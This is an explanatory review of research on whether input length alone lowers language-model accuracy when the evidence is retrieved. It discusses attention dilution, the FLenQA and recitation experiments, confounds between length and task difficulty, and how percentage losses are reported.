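# Input length and language-model reasoning when retrieval is perfect

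## The claim that length alone hurts, and the terms needed to test it

Language models often answer a question correctly when the input is short but get it wrong when the input is long. The usual explanation is that the model fails to find the relevant passage. Newer experiments test whether extra length hurts performance even when the model finds everything it needs.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) illustrate the idea with an arithmetic problem in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. In the problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. The model has to find x3. When the question directly follows the problem, the model answers 146. When 25,000 spaces separate the two, the model restates that x1 is 100, works out that x2 is also 100, and copies the equation for x3. It then concludes that x3 cannot be determined because the value of x2 is missing,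 although it gave that value three lines earlier.

This answer shows the kind of failure at issue, though one answer from an unnamed model proves little. The failure is odd because neither the difficulty of the problem nor missing the relevant passage explains it.

### Tokens, positions and attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words, though spaces can also be tokens. Input length is the number of tokens a model receives before it starts to answer. The context window is the upper limit. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, defines the window as everything the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Many of the company's current models have a window of one million tokens, so 25,000 spaces would fill a fortieth of it. Anthropic also says on that page that accuracy and recall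 get worse as the token count grows, so the dispute is about what causes the decline, not whether it happens.

Each token also has a position number. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most present language models. Its central operation ignores word order, so the original design adds to each token's vector a pattern of sines and cosines computed from the token's position. Many later models instead use a rotary encoding, which turns vectors by an angle proportional to the position number, so the comparison between two tokens depends on how far apart their numbers are. Inserting 25,000 space tokens between a fact and a question about it increases the gap between their position numbers by 25,000, even though the spaces add no information.

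The central operation is attention, the step in which one token draws on others. Each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The model compares the current token's query with the key of every token it can attend to, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The softmax function does the conversion from scores to weights. Call the part of the input that contains everything needed to answer the question the evidence. The share of attention that it receives is then

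$$A_E = \frac{\sum_{j \in E} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i}}, \qquad s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $A_E$ is the attention share of the evidence, a fraction between 0 and 1. $E$ is the set of positions the evidence occupies, and $N$ is the number of tokens the current token can attend to. The score $s_j$ is the dot product of the current token's query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of token $j$, divided by the square root of $d_k$, the number of components in each vector. $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm.

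Length affects the denominator because every visible token adds a positive amount to it, however low its score. Extra tokens therefore shrink the evidence's share of attention unless the scores change to compensate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this as more positions sharing a budget of one, and distinguishes it from the increase in computing time and memory.

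Suppose that the evidence is a single token whose score exceeds that of each of the other $N-1$ tokens by the same amount $C$. Its share of the attention is then $e^C/(e^C + N - 1)$. To keep that share constant as the input grows, $e^C$ must grow in proportion to $N-1$, so $C$ must grow roughly as the logarithm of $N$. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states this requirement and adds that no fixed advantage is enough once the input is long enough. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that a transformer with a finite vocabulary cannot raise its scores without limit, so with enough tokens every individual weight falls below any given threshold.

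These results describe what happens as inputs keep getting longer, so they do not establish whether 25,000 tokens are enough to make a model get a sum wrong. Attention shares also differ between heads. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention heads side by side in each layer, each with its own queries and keys, and a head that scores spaces very low may lose almost none of its attention to them. A smaller share is a change inside the model, and experiments are needed to determine whether it produces wrong answers.

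### Finding the evidence and using it

Du and colleagues start from a common division of long-input tasks into two interleaved processes, identifying the relevant information and using it to solve the problem. By "retrieval" they mean the model's ability to locate and reproduce text from its own input, not the use of a search engine to feed documents to a chatbot. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) had likewise distinguished identifying the key information from reasoning over it in *Same Task, More Tokens*.

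If long inputs do harm only by making the evidence hard to find, a model that has found the evidence should do as well as it does on a short input. Much of the testing of long-input models has relied on this prediction. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, for instance, the experimenter hides a sentence in a long text and asks the model for it. Developers have often taken a high score as a sign that the model can handle long inputs in general.

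Du and colleagues checked the prediction with a recitation test, in which the model must repeat the evidence and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, passed the test on 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems lengthened by 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on such problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

The distinction between finding information and using it is not always clear, though. In the x3 example, the model writes that x2 is 100 and, a few lines later, that x2 is unknown. This could be a failure of reasoning, or a failure to find the earlier statement in the model's own output, which a test of recitation from the input would not detect.

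### The argument in four premises

The case against length is an argument by elimination. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The task is the same at every length.
2. The model retrieves all the evidence.
3. The filler, meaning the tokens added only to make the input longer, does not distract the model.
4. Accuracy still falls.

Therefore length itself is a cause of the fall.

An argument of this kind is only as good as its list of alternatives, and each premise takes some work to secure.

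Much of the older evidence cannot show that length alone hurts. Levy and colleagues objected that earlier benchmarks had varied the length and the task together, so errors could have come from either a longer input or a harder question. They set three conditions for isolating length. The relevant passages must stay the same in every version, the padding (the added filler) must neither contradict them nor interfere with the reasoning, and the experimenter must control where the passages appear in the input.

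Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, left every text at its natural length because they regard padding as a source of artefacts. They claim that this gives stronger causal evidence, but that claim is hard to accept. Their 500 short items come from one reading-comprehension dataset and average about 1,000 tokens, while their 500 long items come from another and average about 95,000. The sharp drop they report, between 40% and 50% of the context window, falls within the range of the long dataset, so the switch between datasets cannot fully explain it. Even within that dataset, however, longer stories come with different questions, which may be harder.

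The recitation test measures retrieval in a separate run, with a prompt to recite the text. Success shows that the model can find the evidence, which is slightly weaker than showing that it found the evidence while answering.

The premise about distraction is probably the most fragile, because irrelevant text can still have an effect. A distractor is irrelevant text that competes with the evidence, for example by sharing its form or contradicting it. Neutral filler neither resembles the evidence nor bears on the question. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found evidence that neutral filler can also do harm. They took the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and measured how added text changed the logit of "Berlin", the raw score from which the model computes the word's probability. A sentence about computers performing mathematical simulations lowered the logit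 by 2.3, and the single word "Calculator" lowered it by 0.2. Since probabilities depend on the exponential of the logit, the sentence cuts the odds of "Berlin" against a rival with an unchanged score by a factor of about ten, and the single word cuts them by less than a fifth. Both additions are so short that length can hardly explain the drops.

Filler's resemblance to the question also doesn't reliably predict how much it hurts accuracy, so an experimenter cannot establish that filler is harmless just by reading it. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), accuracy falls as distractors become more similar to the question. Levy and colleagues expected the same pattern but mostly found the reverse, with passages from unrelated books hurting accuracy more than passages from the same task.

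Measurements show that accuracy falls, but not in every case. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost no accuracy when adding up three variables with 30,000 spaces in the input. So even if the other premises hold, the conclusion applies only to particular models on particular tasks.

### What changes when text is added

Adding text to an input changes at least four things:

- the number of tokens;
- their content;
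- the distance from the evidence to the question, if the text goes between them;
- the attention share of the evidence.

"Length" may mean any of these except content, which an experimenter can change without changing the length. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length and the position of the relevant information constant. Adding documents reduced the performance of most models, by up to 20%. Poor performance on a long input may therefore have causes other than length.

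The other three tend to change together, and an experiment can hold only some of them constant. Du and colleagues used four arrangements. One masks the filler so that the model cannot attend to it, but the filler tokens still count toward the position numbers.

| Arrangement | Number of tokens | Content added | Distance from evidence to question | Attention share of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
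| Essays between evidence and question | grows | unrelated prose | grows | can fall |
| Spaces between evidence and question | grows | very little | grows | can fall |
| Spaces before the evidence | grows | very little | fixed | can fall |
| Masked filler between evidence and question | grows only in the position count | none visible | grows | filler takes none |

The last cell needs a qualification. Masking sets the filler's scores to minus infinity, and since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, the filler drops out of the denominator and receives no attention. But the scores of the visible tokens may still shift because the distances between them have changed, so the evidence may not receive exactly the share it had in the short input.

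Each meaning of "length" leads to a different prediction. If distance lowers accuracy, accuracy should recover when the evidence is right next to the question. If filler lowers accuracy by taking attention, accuracy should recover when the filler is masked, even if the distance stays the same. If accuracy falls in both arrangements, neither explanation is enough alone, but the two might work together or something else might be responsible. No arrangement can hold all three kinds of length constant, because the input would then not be longer in any sense.

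### Percentage points and relative losses

The size of these effects is easy to misread because researchers use the percent sign for two different quantities. A loss in percentage points is the earlier score minus the later one, and a relative loss is that difference divided by the earlier score.

Du and colleagues write that Llama's accuracy on the multiple-choice problems "drops by 24.2%", by which they mean 24.2 percentage points, from 63.2% to 39.0%. The relative loss is about 38%. Wang and colleagues define degradation as a relative loss, so they report a 45.5% degradation when their model's F1 score, a measure of answer quality that runs from 0 to 1, falls from about 0.55 to 0.30. That is a drop of about 25 points on a 100-point scale, nearly the same as Llama's, although the published percentage is almost twice as large.

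*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) uses "%" for both percentage points and relative change in a single section. It reports a "degradation of 12%" for the model Qwen3.5-27B on olympiad mathematics, where the score fell from 74.5 to 62.4. That is a drop of 12 percentage points, or 16% in relative terms. A few lines later, it reports that models generated up to 74% fewer tokens in their reasoning traces, the text a reasoning model produces before its final answer. The 74% is a relative change, from an average of 12,927 tokens to 3,334 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on a set of science questions.

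Measuring a drop in points or as a share of the starting score can lead to different conclusions about the same experiment. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the input, the small open model Mistral-7B lost 34.2 points on school mathematics and 34.8 points on a programming test. The mathematics loss was about half of its starting score of 70.6, while the programming loss was its entire score.

The multiple-choice problems given to Llama had four options each, so random guessing would score about 25%. Llama's accuracy started 38.2 points above that level and fell by 24.2 points. It therefore lost roughly 63% of its advantage over guessing, which is larger than either of the usual figures for the loss.

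## Holding the task fixed while the input grows

Testing whether length lowers accuracy requires asking a model the same question at several input lengths. Wang and colleagues left every text at its natural length, so they asked each question at only one length. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with a context window of 131,072 tokens. Its F1 score averaged 0.565 on texts filling up to 40% of the window and 0.278 on texts filling more than half of it. They describe the steep fall in between as a cliff.

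The short texts came from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase in a single passage. The long ones came from NarrativeQA, whose questions are about long stories. A model that handles paragraphs well and stories badly would score lower on the long texts even if length itself had no effect, so length is confounded with the type of text. Even among the stories, no question appears at two lengths.

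Wang and colleagues accepted this because they distrust changing a text's length. Cutting may remove something the question depends on, padding may add tokens that disturb the model's attention, and either may upset the text's structure. The worry about added tokens is reasonable, since the single word "Calculator" can lower a model's score for "Berlin". But avoiding padding removes one possible source of error and introduces another that is probably larger.

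The position of the cliff is also less certain than it looks. Wang and colleagues located it with five methods, which put it between 41.8% and 45.0% of the window, and they took the agreement as a sign of robustness. But all five methods search only the middle of the window, four between 30% and 60% and the other between 35% and 55%. The first four also share most of their rules. Before the search, Wang and colleagues discarded every answer with an F1 score of exactly 0 or 1. Their scoring gives a 1 to any response that contains the reference answer, so this removed the clearest successes along with the complete failures.

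The same confound arises whenever the material that lengthens an input also makes the question harder. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), GPT-5.4 picked the right option 98.5% of the time from a list of 5 and 49.0% of the time from a list of 640. The longer list has more tokens, but it also has 635 more wrong answers. The study's experiments on length therefore add repeated copies of a neutral 47-token passage, which states that it has no bearing on the question. Such filler can separate length from difficulty, as long as it doesn't change the task.

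### One question at five lengths

Levy and colleagues built a dataset called FLenQA to meet this requirement. It has three tasks with 100 base items each. Every item is a true/false question that takes two facts to answer, and half the answers are true.

- In Monotone Relations, each fact compares two people on a scale such as age, and the question concerns the two people whom neither fact compares directly.
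- In People in Rooms, one fact places a person in a room and the other describes the room. The question asks whether the person is in a room of that description.
- In Simplified Ruletaker, the model gets two facts and a rule and has to decide whether a statement follows from them.

Levy and colleagues generated new items, with random names for the people in them, so that models could not answer from memory. They then used GPT-4 to expand each fact into a paragraph of about 125 tokens without adding information, and checked the results by hand.

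One item states that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker. The question is whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. She is, but showing it requires both facts. The two paragraphs containing these facts make up the shortest version, which has roughly 250 tokens. Longer versions have about 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, so the longest contains around 2,750 tokens of filler.

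There are three kinds of filler. The first repeats the evidence, alternating the two paragraphs until the input is long enough, which takes about twelve copies of each at 3,000 tokens. The second is similar paragraphs from other items in the same task, excluding any that mention Samantha, Julie or Julian. The third is continuous text from a collection of books, with the evidence inserted between sentences. When the filler is irrelevant, the two paragraphs of evidence are placed together at the beginning, middle or end, or separately at random positions. The answer is "True" in every version and follows from the same two sentences.

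Some of the Ruletaker items fit the premise of a fixed task less well. In one, the facts are that Erin is furry and that Erin is good, and the rule is that anything big and good is tall. The model has to decide whether it follows that Erin is tall. It doesn't, because nothing says that Erin is big. This is easy to see in the short version, but the long version presents the filler under the heading "Facts" along with the evidence, so a careful reader would have to go through all of it to make sure that Erin's size never comes up. The task therefore grows with the input when the answer depends on something being absent. The item about Samantha Arnold doesn't have this problem, because its two facts settle the question whatever else the input contains.

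### How accuracy fell

Levy and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and Mixtral 8x7B. Average accuracy fell from 0.92 on the shortest inputs to 0.68 at 3,000 tokens, far below the models' maximum input length. Guessing would score 0.50 on true/false questions, so the models' lead over guessing shrank from 42 points to 18. Some of that loss may not reflect worse reasoning, because a response that gave neither "True" nor "False" counted as wrong.

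The position of the evidence affected how much accuracy fell. Accuracy was often highest when the evidence came last, and most models did better when its two paragraphs were adjacent than when filler separated them. But accuracy fell with length wherever the evidence was placed. When the evidence comes last, adding filler doesn't move it further from the end of the input, so distance alone can't explain the decline.

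The inputs that merely repeat the evidence are the most informative because they remove several of the usual explanations. They contain no irrelevant text, so the model hardly has to search, and a copy of each fact always appears near the end. The evidence's share of attention, $A_E$, can't shrink much either, because each copy adds to both the numerator and the denominator. Levy and colleagues expected no decline in this condition and were surprised to find one. It is unclear how general the decline was, because they write in the text that accuracy fell for all models but in the caption to their graph that some models got worse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy here than with irrelevant filler.

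Repeating the same two paragraphs twelve times makes an unusual input, which might hurt performance independently of length, but repetition isn't always harmful. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models each prompt twice in a row, including the question, and told them not to reason before answering. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and fell significantly in none. Their explanation is that a token can attend only to what comes before it, so a second copy lets every part of the prompt draw on every other part. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the gain came from the repeated content.

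Leviathan and colleagues tested no more than three copies, and they repeated the question as well as the evidence, so their result doesn't rule out harm from twelve copies of the evidence alone. But they found that a few copies can help, which makes it harder to dismiss the decline in FLenQA at longer input lengths by saying that repeated text confuses models.

The content of irrelevant filler also affected accuracy. In inputs where the two facts were separated, Levy and colleagues found that book text mostly lowered accuracy more than similar paragraphs did. Perhaps the similar paragraphs make the input a uniform list in which each entry opens with its main point, whereas in the book version the facts interrupt a story. Whatever the reason, inputs of the same length with the same evidence produced different accuracies, so length can't account for the whole fall from 0.92 to 0.68.

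Asking the models to reason step by step usually raised accuracy by about the same amount at every length, so it still declined as inputs grew. GPT-4, however, benefited more as inputs got longer. For Gemini Pro, the instruction raised accuracy on short inputs and lowered it on long ones.

Levy and colleagues also asked the models to predict the next word of the same texts, without the questions. This task is close to what language models learn in training, and developers often use a related measure, perplexity, as a sign that a model uses its whole input. Next-word accuracy rose with length while reasoning accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.95. That correlation is less informative than it looks, because anything that rises steadily with length will correlate negatively with anything that falls. Still, a model that predicts text better as the input grows is using some of the extra text,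 and a developer who looked only at that measure would miss the decline in reasoning.

### Written steps that leave out the facts

The wrong answers showed four patterns that became more common as inputs grew, though not in every model:

- Models declined to choose, often after remarking that "There is not enough information in the text", although the prompt told them to answer "True" or "False".
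- Models favoured one answer, typically "False".
- When told to reason step by step, models gave the answer before the reasoning.
- The written steps left out more of the facts that the question depended on.

A model that gives its answer before its reasoning loses the benefit of step-by-step prompting, because it generates text in order and the answer can't draw on later steps. The odds of an error were about 3.6 times as high in responses that answered first, and about 3.1 times as high in responses whose steps omitted one or both facts. Levy and colleagues don't give separate ratios for each input length, so part of the association may arise because longer inputs make both these patterns and errors more likely.

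The missing facts matter most for the argument about length. Answering a FLenQA question requires locating two sentences and then combining them. If a model never writes down that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, it may have found the sentence and not copied it, or it may not have found it at all. Output stating that the text lacks information is also to be expected when a model has missed a fact, but it isn't proof, since the model in the x3 example reported a value as missing just after writing it down.

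Levy and colleagues measured coverage somewhat crudely, by searching each response for the two key sentences word for word, so a correct paraphrase would count as an omission. They checked the method by hand on 100 responses and found it reliable. Paraphrase could explain the trend only if models also paraphrased more as inputs got longer, which is possible, but nobody has shown it. The simpler reading is that retrieval got worse. FLenQA therefore supports the premise that the task stays the same much better than the premise that the model retrieves all the evidence. This objection largely doesn't apply to inputs that only repeat the evidence, but most of the study's inputs aren't of that kind. Du and colleagues later kept their problems fixed in a similar way and added the recitation test to address this objection.

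More recent reasoning models copy a great deal from their inputs, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of a model's reasoning trace consists, roughly speaking, of three-word sequences that also occur in the prompt. For Qwen-3.5-Plus the proportion rose from 41.5% with 8,000 tokens of input to 70.8% with 64,000, and it rose in all seven models tested. This measure counts text copied from anywhere in the prompt, so it can rise even when the trace leaves out the one sentence that the answer depends on.

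### FLenQA on later models

Other researchers have since run FLenQA on newer models. In *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation report on large models, all nine models tested lost accuracy as inputs grew to 3,000 tokens. The declines ranged from 7.2% for Llama 3.1 405B to 30.7% for Mistral Large. Llama 3 70B declined by 24.1% and its successor of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B, by 12.9%, so changes in training can roughly halve the loss without increasing model size. Repeated runs of three models gave almost identical averages, so chance is unlikely to explain declines of this size.

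Models still had serious difficulty when the relevant facts were scattered. At 3,000 tokens, GPT-4o answered 96% of questions correctly when both facts were at the beginning and 77% when they were apart. *Eureka* names two main kinds of failure: not identifying the right information and making logical errors when combining it. This fits the evidence from the missing facts and means the newer scores can't be attributed to reasoning alone either.

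Reasoning models narrowed the gap considerably. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 82.0% on the 3,000-token questions, while Phi-4-reasoning, a version of the same model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 97.7%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 96.8%, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 90.8%. The reasoning models still lost some accuracy as inputs grew, but less than the others, and the position of the evidence no longer affected their accuracy. Training a model to reason helped more than the step-by-step instruction had helped most of the models in 2024. Some of the 15.7-point difference between the two versions of Phi-4 may also exist on short inputs, so not all of it can be attributed to better handling of long ones.

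With scores this close to 100%, FLenQA has little left to measure in reasoning models. But Rodionov and colleagues still found losses in four later reasoning models on fixed olympiad problems, which are much harder than comparing two ages.

### Questions that need one passage or two

FLenQA always requires two facts, so it can't show whether longer inputs affect questions that need only one fact less. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on both types, using 200 questions from SQuAD and 200 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from more than one passage. For each question, they kept a window of up to 256 tokens containing the answer and added other text in front of it to reach the chosen length. A response counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer after standard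 text clean-up.

| Input length | SQuAD, GPT-4.1 | HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 | SQuAD, GPT-4.1 mini | HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 63.5% | 57.5% | 54.5% | 50.5% |
| 512 tokens | 59.0% | 40.5% | 54.5% | 32.0% |
| 1,024 tokens | 59.5% | 33.0% | 55.5% | 26.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 57.0% | 30.5% | 52.0% | 26.0% |

GPT-4.1 lost 27.0 points on the two-passage HotpotQA questions and 6.5 on the single-passage SQuAD questions. The abstract says the loss on HotpotQA was nearly twice that on SQuAD, but the scores show it was about four times as large for GPT-4.1 and ten times as large for the smaller model. With 200 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the small drop on SQuAD could be partly chance, while the drop on HotpotQA is too large to be due to chance alone.

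The added text was not neutral, however, because Dhara and Sheth made it from passages belonging to other questions in the same dataset, cut into 128-token pieces. They removed any piece that contained the correct answer, but the remaining pieces are still the same kind of writing as the evidence and are likely to contain names, dates and places that could pass for an answer. This makes them distractors in the sense used here. The pattern of losses also points to distraction. GPT-4.1 lost 17 of its 27 points on HotpotQA when the input grew from 256 to 512 tokens, which takes only about two pieces of filler. It lost another 2.5 points when the input doubled from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. If the number of tokens caused the loss, it would be odd for the first 256 added tokens to do so much more harm than the last 1,024.

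Dhara and Sheth suggest a different explanation, based on attention. They assume that the evidence receives attention in proportion to its share of the tokens. With $s$ tokens of evidence in an input of length $L$, that share is $s/L$. If a question takes $k$ successful steps, and each succeeds in proportion to the attention share, then

$$p_k(L) \propto \left(\frac{s}{L}\right)^k$$

where $p_k(L)$ is the probability of a correct answer. They call this a crude approximation, and the numbers bear them out. When the input grows from 256 to 2,048 tokens, the share falls to an eighth, so accuracy should fall to an eighth of its starting value on one-step questions and to a sixty-fourth on two-step questions. GPT-4.1 in fact kept 90% of its starting accuracy on SQuAD and 53% on HotpotQA.

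Suppose we drop the assumption about attention and assume only that errors multiply over steps. If each step were as reliable as a SQuAD question, two steps would leave $0.90^2$, or about 81%, of the starting accuracy. The measured figure was only 53%, so something besides the extra step must have made the HotpotQA questions more fragile.

The way Dhara and Sheth chose the evidence may explain the steep drop in accuracy on HotpotQA. They built the window around the answer, which doesn't guarantee that it includes the other passage the question needs. Suppose a question asks where the director of a certain film was born. One passage names the director, and the other gives the birthplace. If the window holds only the passage with the birthplace, the model can't know that this person directed the film. With 256 tokens of input, it may still guess correctly because only one birthplace appears.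 Guessing becomes much harder once the filler mentions other people born in other places. Accuracy would then fall steeply because evidence was missing from the start and the filler supplied rival answers, not because the input was longer. A fair comparison of the two types of question would have to keep both passages in the input at every length.

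## Testing whether the model found everything it needed

A wrong answer can show that a model used its evidence badly only if the model had found that evidence. Du and colleagues therefore designed their first experiment to make retrieval as easy as possible. They put the evidence in one unbroken piece at the start of the input, followed by filler and then the question. Earlier research had found that models retrieve text more reliably from the beginning or end of an input than from the middle, and keeping the evidence together meant the model didn't have to gather scattered facts. The filler consists of essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, which needle-in-a-haystack tests also use. The arrangement resembles a long chat in which the user asks at the end about something in the first message.

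### Four tasks divided into evidence and question

The experiment uses four tasks that models usually do well on when the input is short:

- In variable summation, the evidence is a list of 50 integer variables with their values. The question asks for the sum of three of them, chosen at random.
- GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The evidence is the description of the problem together with worked steps, and the question asks for a specific quantity.
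- MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The evidence is the text of the problem, and the question consists of the four options and an instruction to choose one.
- HumanEval is a set of programming problems. The evidence is the first lines of a function with a description of what it should do, and the question is the instruction to write it.

These divisions leave the model with different amounts of work. On GSM8K, the worked steps already give part of the reasoning, so a loss there is partly a failure to use it. In variable summation, the model must pick three variables from a list of 50 that all have the same form. The other 47 are distractors inside the evidence, but they are also present in the short version, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 96% of the sums right. On MMLU, the prompt asks only for the number of the correct option and ends with "The correct option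 is", so the model has no room to write anything down before it answers.

The recitation test uses the same inputs with a different instruction. For the mathematics and variable tasks, the prompt includes a warning that the copy will be checked for an exact match, and it provides the heading under which the copy should begin. A copy with any difference from the original scores zero.

This strict test overstates retrieval failures. Mistral-7B recited 81.5% of the HumanEval problems word for word with no filler, but 98.2% with 15,000 tokens of essays as filler. The function is very unlikely to have been harder to find in the shorter input, so some of the failures must be copying errors or format changes.

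### How much of the loss retrieval could explain

Accuracy fell much further than recitation did, and on variable sums most of the fall came within the first 7,500 tokens of filler. At that length, Llama's accuracy had dropped from 96% to 37% and Mistral's from 68% to 24%, though they still recited 92% and 98% of the items exactly, respectively. With 30,000 tokens, Mistral recited 99% of the lists but got 2% of the sums right.

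On MMLU, Llama recited 970 of the 1,000 items with 30,000 tokens of filler, as many as with none, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 points. Even if Llama had answered all of the other 30 items correctly from the short input and then got every one wrong from the long input because it could not find the evidence, those items would account for only 3 points of the loss. At least 21.2 points must therefore come from items that Llama could recite.

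The same reasoning works for any task:

$$D_R \ge D - f$$

Here $D$ is the total loss of accuracy in percentage points, $f$ is the percentage of items that the model failed to recite at that length, and $D_R$ is the part of the loss that comes from items it did recite. The bound favors the retrieval explanation, because it counts every copying slip as missing evidence and assumes that each one turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The last column of the table gives the bound for all eight combinations of model and task, with 30,000 tokens of essays.

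| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler | Recited exactly with filler | Loss from recited items, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 96.0% | 11.0% | 83.0% | 68.0 points |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | 75.5% | 89.0% | 1.3 points |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% | 21.2 points |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% | 36.8 points |
| Mistral, variable sums | 68.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 65.0 points |
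| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | 36.4% | 84.6% | 18.8 points |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | 33.8% | 68.5% | none |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | 0.0% | 91.0% | 25.8 points |

In six of the eight rows, missing evidence leaves most of the loss, or at least a large part of it, unexplained. The other two rows are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Llama's loss on GSM8K is barely larger than the share of problems it failed to recite, and with 7,500 or 15,000 tokens of filler the loss is slightly smaller than that share. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so a remainder of 1.3 points means little.

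At 30,000 tokens, Mistral failed to recite 31.5% of the MMLU items. Its score fell by 20.3 points, so failed retrieval could in principle explain the whole loss. Mistral probably failed on so many items because its context window holds about 32,000 tokens and the filler nearly fills it. At 15,000 tokens, it still recited 98.6% of the items but lost 16.9 points, of which failed retrieval could explain only 1.4. The claim that these inputs stay well within the models' limits is therefore true of Llama, whose window is four times as large, but not of Mistral at the longest setting.

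The abstract reports losses of "13.9%–85%", meaning percentage points. The two ends of this range come from different models, tasks and lengths. The 85 is Llama's loss on variable sums with 30,000 tokens of filler. In the detailed results for essay filler, 13.9 appears only as Mistral's loss on MMLU with 7,500 tokens. Llama's losses on GSM8K at the three lengths (5.4, 9.0 and 12.3 points) all fall below the range. At 30,000 tokens, the losses run from 12.3 to 85 points.

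### Copying on request and finding while solving

The bound assumes that if a model can recite an item in one run, it also finds the item's evidence in the separate run where it has to answer. Du and colleagues defend their test by arguing that some earlier studies measured retrieval on one task and problem solving on another, and that a perfect score on the first doesn't rule out retrieval failures on the second. Using the same problems for both is an improvement. But the objection also applies, with less force, to two runs on the same problem with different instructions, and Du and colleagues don't address this.

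A model told to copy may well attend to its input differently from a model told to solve. Copying proceeds in order, and each word the model writes helps it find the next one. To add up three variables, it has to look up values in three separate places in the list, guided only by the variables' names. Llama could be good at copying and bad at these lookups once the list is thousands of tokens away. The gap between recitation and accuracy is also largest for variable summation, which is consistent with this explanation. The prompt for that task asks the model to think step by step, so its written answers should often show which values it used. Du and colleagues don't report how often the three values were right, which would separate wrong values from wrong additions without another run.

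The two MMLU prompts also differ in the output they require. The recitation prompt lets Llama write out the whole problem, while the solving prompt makes it choose an option immediately. Llama might be able to recite the problem but fail to use enough of it when choosing. Whether that is a failure of retrieval or of reasoning depends partly on how the terms are defined. Llama passed the recitation test, but the argument by elimination holds only if it also retrieved the evidence while answering.

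Du and colleagues may already have data that bear on this. They prompted the model to recite the text "and then think and answer", so the responses should contain both a recitation and an answer. They don't report accuracy for these runs. Those figures wouldn't settle the question, though, because the model would be answering just after copying out the evidence, which is roughly the idea behind the remedy they later propose.

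The premise has even less support for the closed models. According to the abstract, five models lose accuracy despite perfect retrieval, but the recitation test covered only Llama and Mistral. The paper's explanation is that the closed models sometimes refused to recite evidence from a long input. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini probably retrieve better than the two small open models, but the paper assumes that they found the evidence without testing it.

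### Retrieval in the middle of a solution

The difference between the two situations can be large. In one experiment in *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave models a long dictionary of numbered entries, each with a random string as its value. In the direct version, the prompt includes the number to look up, while in the other it includes a mathematics problem whose solution is that number, so the model must solve it before looking up the entry. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Du and colleagues tested, gave the right string 80.6% of the time in the direct version and 27.1% in the other, averaged over inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The models' accuracy on the mathematics stayed high, so mistakes there don't explain the gap.

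Whitecross and Rahimi then checked whether the models had just lost track of what to look up. They took runs in which the model had solved the problem, stopped each one where the lookup began, and inserted the correct number and the exact characters that come before the string in the dictionary, so the model only had to copy the string. Llama copied it correctly in 40.7% of cases. In one run, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B worked out the right number but gave a wrong string, and it gave the same wrong string again when they supplied the beginning of the correct entry.

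This is good evidence that a model that can copy information on request may still fail to copy it while solving a problem, but it doesn't show that Llama lost as much of its evidence in Du and colleagues' experiment. The dictionary's entries all resemble one another, so the long versions are full of distractors, and random strings are harder to copy than ordinary sentences. The models in *RecaLLM* also lost the information after a stretch of reasoning, whereas Llama answers MMLU questions without reasoning first, so the finding can't explain the 21.2-point loss there. It might explain some of the loss on variable sums, where the model is supposed to reason before answering.

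A more direct check is to make the model report its evidence along with its answer. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, numbered the lines of each input and asked for an answer and the numbers of all the lines it was based on. ("Retrieval" in their title mainly refers to a search engine selecting passages for a model.) In one test, they hid two facts among unrelated one-sentence facts and asked a question that needed both. They had screened the unrelated facts so that models wouldn't confuse them with the two that mattered. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length from 10,000 to 1 million characters (roughly 200,000 tokens).

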